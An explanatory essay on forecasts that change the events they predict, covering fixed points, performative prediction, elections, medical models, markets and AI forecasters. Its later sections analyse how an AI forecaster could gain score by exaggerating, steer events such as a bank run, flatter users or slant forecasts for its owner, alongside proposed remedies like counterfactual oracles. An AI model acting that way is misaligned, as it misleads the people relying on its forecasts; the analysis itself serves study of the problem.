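Both kinds of uncertainty affect the metro line. Suppose it is 2031 and the city council has yet to vote on the money. The assistant's 70% still combines a 75% chance of approval with a 90% chance of opening on time after approval and 10% after a refusal. The expected Brier score is

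0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

Once the council has voted, the assistant can say either 90% or 10%. In both cases the expected score is

0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

The vote therefore accounts for 0.12 of the 0.21. If the deciding councillors haven't made up their minds, a better assistant might improve on the 75%, but it couldn't remove the uncertainty in 2031.

Some of the remaining 0.09 may come from facts that already exist, such as an engineer's report of water leaking into a tunnel. If the report is public but buried in a thousand pages of planning documents, an assistant that reads more carefully than today's could find it and lower its forecast. If the contractor has kept the report private, greater intelligence may not help much without access to the contractor's files. The rest comes from things that haven't happened yet, such as a steel shortage in 2032.

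## What happens when a forecast changes the event it predicts?

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described how a rumour could ruin a healthy bank. Depositors hear that the bank is about to fail and rush to withdraw their savings. Banks don't keep all their deposits in cash, so this one runs out of money and does fail. Merton called such a prediction a *self-fulfilling prophecy*.

A *self-fulfilling forecast* makes the predicted event more likely because people hear it or act on it. A *self-defeating forecast* makes the event less likely, as when drivers hear that a road will be jammed and take another one. An assistant asked whether a bank will fail would have to predict how depositors would react to its answer, even if it knew everything about the bank's finances.

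### Three kinds of reaction

Let *f*(*p*) be the chance that an event happens if the forecaster announces the probability *p*. The forecast is correct only if *f*(*p*) = *p*, and a forecast that meets this condition is called a *fixed point*.

Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing this year if the announced forecast of failure is below 30%. If the forecast is 30% or higher, depositors start a run and the chance rises to 90%. A forecast of 5% would be correct, and so would a forecast of 90%. A forecaster who knew everything about the bank and its depositors would still have two correct forecasts to choose from, and the choice would probably decide whether the bank survived.

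In an epidemic, people may take more precautions the worse the forecast is. Suppose that when a forecaster announces a probability *p* that a city's hospitals will run out of beds, the actual chance becomes *f*(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.6*p*. If the forecaster announces 80%, the chance falls to 32%. If the forecaster announces 32%, people are less careful and the chance is about 61%. Only a forecast of 50% matches the chance that results from announcing it. A forecaster who announced 80% might later face criticism for alarming people over nothing, even if the warning kept the hospitals from running out of beds.

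Sometimes people react to a forecast in a way that makes every possible forecast wrong. Suppose an enemy commander reads the forecasts of whether he will attack tonight. He wants to surprise everyone, so he attacks if the forecast is below 50% and otherwise stays in camp. A forecast below 50% should then have been 100%, and a forecast of 50% or more should have been 0%. The forecaster does best by saying 50%, which limits the Brier score to 0.25.

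### Does a correct forecast usually exist?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing them can make them false. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani (in *The Predictability of Social Events*) and Herbert Simon (in a separate paper) replied that a correct public forecast exists as long as people's reaction to it is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

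A correct forecast of a single probability must exist if the graph of *f* has no jumps. The chance *f*(0) can't be below 0, and *f*(1) can't be above 1, so the graph starts on or above the diagonal line where the forecast equals the chance, and ends on or below it. Without a jump, the graph must meet that line somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both papers used, extends this result to many quantities at once. The commander leaves no correct forecast because his reaction jumps across the line. The bank's depositors also react with a jump, but their graph meets the line on both sides of the jump, so a correct forecast can exist even when *f* isn't continuous.

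*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), published in the philosophy journal *Inquiry*, attempts to refute Simon. Another critic objected to Simon's use of continuous variables. Voters come in whole numbers, so a candidate's share of the vote can't take every value, but in an electorate of millions the steps are so small that some forecast will be almost exactly right. The objection is stronger when the outcome depends on one person, like the commander.

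The theorem guarantees only that a correct forecast exists. There may be several, as with the bank, and some may lead to disaster. The forecaster may be unable to find any of them. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that forecasters in Grunberg and Modigliani's model of a commodity market have to know every equation in the model, including how much suppliers will believe the forecast.

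For example, suppose farmers plant more of a crop when they expect a higher price, so that it sells for 150 − 0.5*P* dollars a tonne when they expect a price of *P* on average. If every farmer believes the forecast, the correct forecast is $100. If half of them ignore it and expect last year's price of $120, the correct forecast is $96. If the forecaster wrongly assumes in this second case that every farmer will believe the forecast, and so announces $100, the crop will sell for $95.

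Palacio-Vera reaches a more hopeful conclusion with a model in which people revise their expectations after each mistake. He calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite "hermits". Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. If a group contains many hermits, a forecaster who could predict correctly in private can also do so in public, even without knowing how many people believe the forecast. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast, a public forecast can be right even when a correct private one is impossible, so being believed matters more to a forecaster of bank runs than being well informed.

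But the guarantee can fail when a forecast draws on a lot of information. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied an economy whose members trade under uncertainty. He found that even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Learning from the reaction

A forecaster who doesn't know how people will react can announce a forecast, see what happens and adjust it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this succeeds. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that predicts a customer will default on a loan charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

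They distinguish a stable model from an optimal one. A *stable* model makes the best predictions for the outcomes that result from using it, so retraining on those outcomes doesn't change it. An *optimal* model has the best expected score when its influence on the outcomes is included. Their example is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In one version, the chance of heads is 0.6 + 0.2*p*, where *p* is the forecast probability of heads. The stable forecast is 75%, which is correct and has an expected Brier score of 0.188. The optimal forecast is about 83%. The true chance is then only 77%, but the expected score improves to 0.183 because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

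The Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the event, but here the forecast does affect it. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* discusses the same problem for AI oracles. Whether an AI would exploit this problem depends on what its training rewards.

*Repeated retraining* means fitting a new model to the outcomes that followed the last one. When the forecast is a single probability, the forecaster announces *p*, observes how often the event happens and announces that frequency next time. In the epidemic example, a forecaster who starts at 80% would then announce 32%, 61%, 44% and 54%, getting closer to 50% each time. If the reaction were *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, 50% would again be the only correct forecast, but a forecaster who started at 80% would alternate between 20% and 80% forever.

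Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most the outcomes can shift per unit of change in the model, γ is the least curvature of the scoring penalty, and β limits how fast the penalty's slope can change. For one probability and the Brier score, γ and β are equal, so the condition means that changing the forecast by one point must always change the chance of the event by less than one point. The chance changes by 0.6 points in the epidemic example, which meets the condition, and by exactly one point in the alternating example, which just fails it.

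A stable forecast can still be a poor one. Suppose the councillors who must vote on the metro money read the assistant's forecast first, and the chance that they approve the money equals the forecast. The line has a 90% chance of opening on time after approval and a 10% chance after a refusal, so

*f*(*p*) = 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*.

Retraining leads to a forecast of 50%, which is correct, but its expected Brier score is 0.25, the worst of any forecast the assistant could make. If the assistant announced 100%, the line would open on time 90% of the time and the expected score would be 0.10. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a similar example, in which retraining converges on the worst-scoring model when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Accuracy alone can't determine which forecast the assistant should give the councillors, because the forecast affects whether the city gets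 its metro.

*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the retraining result to neural networks by treating outcomes as a response to a model's predictions instead of its internal parameters. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes a method that makes smaller changes at each retraining. In the alternating example, a forecaster who moved only halfway from 80% towards the observed 20% would reach the correct 50% in one step.

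*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) showed that forecasters can stay calibrated even when people's reactions change abruptly with the forecast, if they choose their forecasts partly at random. A forecaster facing the commander could announce 49% on half the nights and 51% on the others. The commander attacks every time he reads 49% and never when he reads 51%. If we check calibration by rounding forecasts to the nearest 10%, events given 50% happened half the time. Yet the forecasts are useless as probabilities, because each is about 50 points from the outcome. Perdomo proved that forecasts can pass very demanding calibration tests while explaining none of the variation in what happens.

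Forecasters may also not know how strongly a decision-maker will react. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) shows that the forecast with the smallest average squared error is then generally biased. Suppose inflation will be 4% if the central bank ignores a forecast, and the bank is equally likely to ignore it or to lower inflation by the amount of the forecast. A forecast of 2.67% would equal the average outcome and have an average squared error of 1.78. A forecast of 2.4% would have a smaller error, 1.60, even though inflation would then average 2.8%. The lower forecast has the smaller error because the bank reacts less to it, so inflation varies less.

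### Elections

A forecast can influence an election by changing whom people vote for. *Public opinion polls self fulfilling prophecies* describes the *bandwagon effect*, in which people switch to the leading candidate and help make the poll come true. Other people switch to the trailing candidate, which is called the *underdog effect*. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, reports that researchers disagree about how strong the two effects are. If they were equally strong, they would cancel out and the forecast wouldn't change the result.

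A forecast can also affect whether people vote. In experiments published in 2020, Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes found that forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning made people more certain of the result and less likely to vote. A probability can make a close race look decided. For example, a candidate expected to get 52% of the vote in a two-way race, with a standard error of two points, has about an 84% chance of winning.

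Suppose a candidate has 510,000 supporters who plan to vote and her opponent has 490,000. If a confident forecast persuades 4% of her supporters to stay home and all her opponent's supporters still vote, she gets 489,600 votes and loses. If she were ten points ahead, losing the same 4% would not change the result.

Westwood and colleagues tested turnout with a game in which voting cost participants money, so the size of the effect in a real election is uncertain. They also found that Americans who had expected a decisive result in 2016 were less likely to report voting, but this is only a correlation. People who care little about politics might be more confident about the result and less inclined to vote.

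### Patients

In medicine, a forecast can change the outcome even if only one doctor reads it. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses predictions about patients in a coma. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect a poor outcome, the patient dies. The death seems to confirm the prediction, but nobody finds out whether the patient would have recovered.

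*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm patients and still distinguish well between those who will live and those who will die. Its example is a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with late-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people. The hospital builds a model to predict six-month survival and treats only the patients with the best forecasts, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would benefit most.

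With invented figures for 100 patients of each kind, the result could be as follows:

| Tumour | Model's forecast of survival | Survivors when all are treated | Survivors under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing | 50% | 50 | 30 |

Under the new policy, 20 more patients die within six months, yet the model appears to improve. Medical researchers often measure a model's discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. This chance rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the patients with the worse forecasts now die more often. In the preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues report simulations in which harmful models gained more than 0.1 on this measure. The simulations don't show that a real hospital has harmed patients in this way.

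A calibration check would show that something had changed, because only 30% of the patients given a 50% chance survived. But if the hospital retrained the model on the new outcomes, it would forecast 30% for fast-growing tumours and be calibrated again. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that a model that is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, without retraining, can't have improved anyone's outcome. Either the hospital treated the same patients as before, or the changes in treatment made no difference.

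A useful medical forecast should often look less accurate once doctors act on it. If doctors give preventive drugs to everyone with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients will have one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show how to interpret a change in a model's discrimination (how well it separates patients who have the event from those who don't). They cover the simplest case, where the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic and doctors treated either everyone or no one before they had the model.

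| Whom doctors now treat | Whom they treated before | If discrimination rises | If discrimination falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients likely to do well | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The effect can also preserve an outdated forecast. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. A model might put stem-cell transplant recipients in this group. If ECMO later improved enough to save many of them, the hospital wouldn't notice, because none of them would receive it.

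### Markets

When a trader acts on a forecast, the trading can remove the opportunity to profit without affecting the event. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a song reaches number one sells for 60 cents. A trader's AI system correctly puts the chance at 70%, so each contract is worth 10 cents more than it costs. The trader's purchases push the price up, and once it reaches 70 cents, there is no expected profit in buying more. The song's chance is still 70%, but the forecast that the contract is underpriced is no longer true because the trader acted on it.

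Hürriyet Daily News reports that Theo Summer, a co-founder of the forecasting company Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The claim comes from someone who sells forecasts, and the newspaper cites no trading records. Even if it is true, luck may have played a part, because newspapers are unlikely to report on traders who lose $35.

The claimed profit would mean his money doubled about every two weeks. At that rate, $1.9 million would become about $100 billion in another seven months. No prediction market could pay that, so such a run must end, either because the bets grow too large for the market or because other traders find the same opportunities.

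Veniamin Veselovsky, Preseen's other co-founder, told the newspaper that AI systems will soon dominate these markets and leave little profit for ordinary investors. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of Mantic, thinks AI forecasts are probably already having a small effect on financial markets, because some of his customers trade on them. Neither gives a figure for how much mispricing AI traders have removed. If AI traders remove much of it, anyone who can see the price will get much of the benefit of their forecasts for free.

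A market price is a public forecast, so it can also affect the event. If traders pushed the price of a contract on the bank's failure to 40 cents, depositors might read that as a 40% chance and start the run.

### How a good record can hide the effect

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 banks like the one in the first example a 90% chance of failing, and 90 of them fail. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.09. If the forecaster had said 5% for each bank, five would have failed, and those forecasts would have been perfectly calibrated too. The forecaster's record contains only the forecasts and the outcomes, so it doesn't show that the forecasts caused 85 of the failures.

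Eurasia Review gives a hypothetical example in which a company's model predicts that an employee will resign within a year, so her managers take her off a training programme and stop considering her for promotion. She resigns months later, and the company counts the prediction as correct. If the company then retrains the model on her case, the model learns from the managers' behaviour as well as hers. The article recommends recording the forecast, what the institution did because of it, and the outcome.

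That record would show that the managers reacted, but not whether their reaction caused her to leave. The company could test this by hiding some forecasts from managers at random. Suppose the model gives 200 employees a 40% chance of resigning, and managers see the forecasts for only 100 of them. If 40 of those 100 resign but only 25 of the others do, about 15 of the resignations are probably due to the managers' reaction. The 40% forecast is correct only for the employees whose managers saw it.

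Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a similar trial for medical models, in which randomly chosen caregivers can use the model and others can't. Researchers then compare how the patients fare instead of how accurate the forecasts are. In the 1960s Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson ran a related experiment in a school. They told teachers that certain pupils would do exceptionally well, but they had picked those pupils at random. The pupils' test scores rose more than the others', and because the selection was random, the likely cause was the teachers' expectations. Later researchers have disputed how large this effect is.

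When nobody can run a trial, there may be natural comparisons. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests looking at patients whose doctors had no AI prediction, or who received treatment despite a pessimistic one, and giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. These comparisons are less reliable than a trial, because doctors who ignore a pessimistic prediction may have seen signs of recovery that the model missed. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses the related problem of detecting from a stream of data that a model's predictions are changing the data.

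The effect of a public forecast is harder to test, because a forecaster can't hide a national election forecast from half the voters. Most current evidence on AI accuracy also comes from tests in which the forecasts hardly affect the outcome. When a bot in FutureEval predicts how many cars Tesla will deliver, almost nobody acts on its answer. If millions of people consult the same assistant in the 2030s, its forecasts of bank failures or traffic jams could be less accurate than its test scores suggest, or they could come true because people act on them.

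### When the effect is negligible

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* lists four conditions for a self-fulfilling prophecy. Someone must find the prediction credible, they must use it, the outcome must be sensitive to how they use it, and the prediction must come true as a result. The woman who asks about the metro may believe the 70% and buy a flat because of it, but that won't delay the tunnelling. *f*(*p*) is 70% whatever the assistant tells her, so she can treat the answer like a weather forecast.

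The same is true of most private questions about large events, such as next month's inflation or the winner of an election. The main exceptions are questions about the user's own actions and questions from people with power over the event. If the mayor asks about the metro and gives up on the project because the answer is 30%, the forecast has changed the line's chances even though only one person heard it.

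An assistant's private answers can also change the event they predict if enough people get them. If a bank has 10,000 depositors with equal savings, one who hears "40%" and withdraws everything takes only 0.01% of the deposits. But if all 10,000 ask the same assistant and get the same answer, the effect is the same as if the assistant had published it, and they may start a run.

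## Does the AI have reason to say what it expects?

An AI system tends to give the kind of answer its training rewarded, which isn't always the answer that best fits its evidence. A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score is guaranteed to reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) reports that most research on scoring rules assumes this condition, and cites an explicit statement of it from 1956. When people react to a forecast, a dishonest forecast can score better than an honest one. An assistant may also slant its forecasts toward what its user already believes or what benefits the company that owns it.

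### When a false forecast scores better

Suppose a start-up needs new investors to survive the year, and the investors all read the same AI's forecast. If the AI announces a probability *p* that the company will survive, the actual chance becomes

*f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.7*p*.

The only correct forecast is two thirds, because 0.2 + 0.7 × 2/3 = 2/3. But it doesn't get the best score:

| Announced chance of survival | Actual chance | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
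|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 67% | 67% | 0.22 |
| 70% | 69% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

One in ten of the companies that the AI calls certain to survive will fail, but this false certainty receives less than half the penalty of the honest forecast. Even announcing 0% receives a slightly smaller penalty than the honest forecast.

The expected Brier score is the uncertainty of the event, *f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the chance of the event, plus the squared error in the forecast. Forecasters who can affect the event can also reduce its uncertainty, by pushing its chance away from 50%. A small exaggeration of the correct forecast adds very little to the score, because the error is squared, but reduces the uncertainty by more. Some exaggeration therefore improves the expected score unless the correct forecast is 0%, 50% or 100%, or small changes in the forecast don't affect the event.

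*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there is some way people could react to a forecast that makes the only correct forecast score worse than an incorrect one. It also proves that if people's reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth reactions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never correct, except possibly when it is 0% or 100%.

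They also calculated how far the best-scoring forecast can be from the truth. For a yes-or-no question and the Brier score,

error ≤ influence × distance of the forecast from 50%.

The influence is the maximum change in the actual chance for each point of change in the forecast. If the influence is 0.2, a best-scoring forecast of 90% can be off by up to 8 points, and the limit for any best-scoring forecast is 10. A best-scoring forecast can also be up to 12.5 points from the forecast that would have been correct. For the start-up, the influence is 0.7, so the formula allows an error of up to 35 points at a forecast of 100%, although the actual error is 10.

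Oesterheld and colleagues completed 948 simulations of randomly chosen reactions, each with five possible outcomes. The average error was equivalent to overstating one outcome by about 7 points and understating another by the same amount. The simulations used simple mathematical models, so they don't show how large the errors would be with real investors.

### Could a predictor steer events?

A forecaster steers events if it chooses a forecast for its effect on what happens. The start-up's founders might be grateful for that, but an accuracy score takes no account of whether the outcome is good. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI announces the probability *p* of a run on a bank, and the actual chance becomes

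*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

A forecast of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would be correct if the AI announced it. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, so the score doesn't favour the forecast that probably saves the bank over the one that probably ruins it. The AI can get a better score by announcing that a run is certain, which raises the chance of a run to about 95% and gives an expected score of 0.05. Training purely for this score would reward the AI for helping to ruin the bank.

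Stuart Armstrong's post *Predicting perverse donors* considers a more extreme possibility. An AI that only makes predictions can't carry out a strange plan itself, but its predictions might lead people to do things they would never otherwise have considered. Armstrong thinks this depends on whether strange predictions would confirm themselves more reliably than ordinary ones, which he says is very hard to tell, and on whether the AI could find them. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* adds that attempts to make the world more predictable could be very dangerous even if they don't end with a forecast that comes true.

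In Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), people at a company that has built a prediction machine argue about whether it will learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies. The answer depends largely on how they train it.

Training a model on questions that have already resolved, as Mantic did, doesn't reward it for steering events, because its answers can't change what has already happened. A model trained this way could still cause a bank run by accident if people read its forecasts.

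Repeated retraining on the outcomes of published forecasts doesn't reward steering either, because each round treats the recorded outcomes as fixed and the model gets no reward for changing them. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that several methods of this kind lead to honest forecasts under suitable conditions. But which honest forecast the model reaches can depend on its starting point. In the bank example, a model that started at 50% would drift down to 10%, while one that started at 70% would drift up to 90%.

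Developers reward steering when they test several forecasters on live events and keep the one with the best score. Suppose a company released two versions of its AI, one honest and one that always announced 100%, each advising investors in a different set of start-ups. The honest version would score 0.22 on average and the other 0.10 (lower is better), so the company would keep the exaggerator, even if nobody had designed it to influence anyone. According to a comment in *predictors as agents*, testing many random versions of a model and choosing the best would have this effect, but the usual method of training neural networks, which improves a model in small steps, wouldn't necessarily.

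People also disagree about whether a system would have to recognise itself in its own picture of the world. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, suggested that a prediction machine might represent itself only as one more object, with no special connection to the forecast it was making. One reply was that training favours simple models, and a model is simpler if it uses the same machinery to make forecasts and to predict its own behaviour. Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, describes how a machine could reach a self-fulfilling forecast without representing itself. Its operators ask the same question repeatedly, and each time it takes its previous answer into account as another fact about the world, until the answer stops changing.

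The evidence for steering consists of proofs, thought experiments and small simulations, none of which shows a working AI forecasting system steering events. Current systems have little opportunity to do so because few people act on their forecasts. That could change in the 2030s if a developer trains an assistant on live results from millions of users.

### Ways to remove the incentive

A different scoring rule helps only in some cases. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that keep the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the actual chance, provided the forecast's influence is limited. But these rules must penalize the same error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might have millions of dollars at stake near 67% and a few cents near 50%. An AI trained with such a rule might forecast badly near 50%. With three or more outcomes,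 no proper scoring rule can guarantee such small errors. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) presents a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, in a model of yes-or-no forecasting that includes audits.

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads. Most of the time, people see the answer and the oracle gets no reward. Occasionally, at random, software hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. The oracle can't improve its score by influencing readers, because nobody reads the answers that are scored.

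Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network's forecast was public, a company made 70% of what it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what a company would make if nobody saw the forecast, so it predicted 6 for a company that would make 6. Once that forecast was public, the company made 7.8. Only a public forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

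A counterfactual oracle thus predicts what would happen if nobody knew its answer. Such a prediction can be useful as a warning. In the epidemic example, the mayor needs to know that the chance is 80% without a warning, even if the warning then lowers it to 32%. The prediction is less useful to an investor who wants to know how a company will do after everyone has read the forecast.

The method also requires people to go without some answers. If the software hides one answer in a hundred, 10,000 questions produce only 100 outcomes to learn from. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody must test the treatment even when the answer is hidden. Nobody can put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might then predict a world in which people had read the second's answer. This rule would be hard to enforce if several companies offered oracles.

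Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can choose only from a short list of answers, such as yes and no. This leaves little room for persuasion or hidden messages, but a single "yes" could still start a bank run.

Honesty is also hard to reward when someone asks an AI to predict the results of several possible actions, because only the chosen action produces an outcome to score. Suppose a city is choosing between two contractors for its metro line, a new one with a 70% chance of finishing on time and an old one with a 5% chance. If the AI reports both chances honestly, the city hires the new contractor and the AI's expected Brier score is 0.21, where lower is better. If the AI falsely gives the new contractor no chance, the city hires the old one, so the false forecast is never scored and the AI's expected score for its honest 5% forecast is about 0.05.

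Rubi Hudson, one of Oesterheld's co-authors, has proposed making predictors compete in such cases, with each rewarded only for scoring better than its rival. Making the outcome easier to predict then helps both equally, so neither gains from it. A false forecast is also risky. If the rival gives the new contractor a 70% chance and the city believes it, the rival's expected penalty is 0.21, while that of the AI that made the false forecast is 0.70. The method works only if the rival knows about as much. A better-informed AI might still gain by steering the city towards whichever option its rival understood least.

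*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, proposes using a language model as a predictor and choosing carefully what it predicts. For example, a user could ask what a team of human engineers would conclude about the metro line in a world without advanced AI. The model would then predict people's work rather than the effects of its own answer. Hubinger and colleagues consider this the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman abilities from such models. However, the answer describes an imagined world, which may differ from the real one in ways that matter to the forecast. The answer is also only about as good as the people in that imagined world could produce.

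In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would have no goals of its own. It would develop theories to explain what it observed and answer questions with probabilities based on those theories. If developers could build it as intended, it would have no reason to prefer a predictable world. But investors and depositors would still react to its forecasts, so it could cause a bank run without any incentive to.

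### Agreeing with the user

An assistant can also slant a forecast towards what its user already thinks. Developers often train chat models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because the update had made it too flattering and agreeable. Next Big Idea Club's *The Future Is Too Important to Leave to the Algorithms*, a summary of Carissa Véliz's book *Prophecy*, goes further, calling language models "designed to sound plausible, validate our opinions".

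Suppose the woman who wants the flat tells her assistant she is sure the metro line will open on time, then asks how likely that is. The evidence supports 70%, but the assistant says 80%. This worsens its expected Brier score only from 0.21 to 0.22, so the problem might not show up even over hundreds of such questions. Benchmarks such as ForecastBench wouldn't reveal it, because their questions don't mention what a user hopes will happen. A good rank on them is therefore weak evidence that an assistant won't change its forecasts to please her.

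An assistant is sometimes right to move its forecast towards the user's view. If she works for the contractor and knows that the tunnels are finished, her confidence is evidence and the forecast should rise. To measure how far the assistant moves without good reason, researchers would need to vary the user's stated opinion without giving the assistant any new reason to believe it.

Training a model on outcomes doesn't reward it for agreeing with users, but if a developer then trains it to be a pleasant assistant, the tendency to agree could return.

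### Who benefits from the forecast?

The company that owns an assistant may profit if people expect a particular future. It could hold a million contracts that pay $1 each if an event happens and now trade at 60 cents. If its assistant tells millions of users that the chance is 65% when the evidence supports 60%, their purchases might push the price to 65 cents. The company would make $50,000 if it could sell all its contracts at that price. The false forecast would add only 0.0025 to the assistant's expected Brier score on that question.

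People with money at stake have already tried to interfere with the facts behind such contracts. According to Next Big Idea Club's summary, strangers threatened a journalist to make him change his reporting on an Israeli missile strike in Iran so they could win a $900,000 bet on a prediction market.

Véliz makes a broader argument about power in *Prophecy* (2026). *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (The Philosopher, 2026) quotes the book's central lesson, that predictions are often "power moves disguised as quests for knowledge". Véliz tells the story of an astrologer at the court of Louis XI of France who predicted that a lady would die within a week. When she did, the king suspected that the astrologer had either murdered her to prove himself right or could see the future too well. He planned to have the man thrown out of a window, but first asked the astrologer to predict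 his own death. The astrologer answered that he would die three days before the king, and the king spared him.

*The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (Véliz, 2026) applies the argument to technology executives. Véliz argues that an executive who predicts that his product will be the most important in history is selling it, and that people who believe him may buy it and so make the prediction come true. Alarming predictions can serve the same purpose if they persuade people to give more power to someone who promises to control the danger. She therefore recommends asking who benefits from a prediction, what evidence supports it and whether the forecaster has a conflict of interest.

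These are good questions, but the answers don't show whether a forecast is wrong. A drug company profits when people expect its new drug to work, and the drug may still work. El Español's *¿Es la IA el nuevo oráculo de Delfos?* (2026) says the riskiest step in Véliz's argument is treating science-based forecasts as fundamentally no different from older prophecies. But Véliz doesn't treat all forecasts as equally bad. In a passage of the book that The Irish Times quotes, she says superforecasters' low estimates of the risk from AI are probably closer to accurate than another group's much higher ones.

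People can score published forecasts, which is the important difference from astrology. If an owner added 10 percentage points to every forecast, only about 60 of every 100 independent events given a 70% chance would happen. With honest forecasts, 60 or fewer would happen only about 2% of the time. An owner who wants people to trust the assistant therefore has a reason not to slant all its forecasts.

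A score is much less useful for detecting occasional dishonesty. If an assistant made 1,000 forecasts and exaggerated only the ten that mattered most to its owner, by 20 points each, its average Brier score would worsen by just 0.0004. Its record also wouldn't show whether a forecast came true because people believed it.

Véliz also objects that technology companies choose which questions the public discusses. Similarly, an assistant's owner could publish an honest record of its predictions about inflation and elections, but never let it estimate the chance that the owner's next product will fail.

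## Can an AI tell you what you will choose?

Suppose a man is about to start a year-long evening course in accounting. He asks his assistant whether he will finish, and it answers that there is a 90% chance he will give up. The assistant is honest and has the records of thousands of earlier students. But unlike the woman who asked about the metro, who couldn't affect the tunnelling, he can set out to prove the forecast wrong.

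If a person is determined to do the opposite of whatever anyone tells him he will do, nobody can correctly tell him what he will do. Philosophers call this the *paradox of predictability*. It seems to hold even in a *deterministic* world, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including whether the man finishes his course. His question would then have a definite answer, but the assistant still couldn't give it to him.

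### The contrary student

Suppose first that the assistant must answer either "quit" or "finish", and that the man will do the opposite, like the enemy commander who read the forecasts of his own attack. Even if the assistant anticipates this and switches its answer, it will be wrong, because he reacts to its final answer. Ismael (2016) observes in *The Paradox of Predictability* that most people think they could adopt such a policy and that nothing would stop them from carrying it out.

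Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that keeping the prediction secret may not help. Suppose the man's college makes the forecast and doesn't tell him, but he has all the college's information and enough time to repeat its calculation. If that information implied that he would quit, he would work this out and finish, so the information would have implied something false. In the 2030s, he might be able to learn the prediction just by asking the same assistant the same question.

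A forecaster can also reveal a secret prediction by acting on it. Scriven's example is an insurer who turns down a driver with a bad record. The driver infers that the insurer expects him to have another accident, drives more carefully and proves the insurer wrong.

One objection is that people would have to do whatever was predicted by somebody who knew everything about them. Scriven replied with an experiment in which somebody guesses aloud whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. Each guess has a one-in-two chance of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have announced. After ten rounds, the chance that none matched is about one in 1,000, so he has almost certainly defied the perfect prediction at least once.

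Defying a prediction doesn't require a special human freedom, because, as Scriven noted, a computer can easily be programmed to be contrary. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) goes further and argues that we can learn nothing about the nature of determinism from the paradox.

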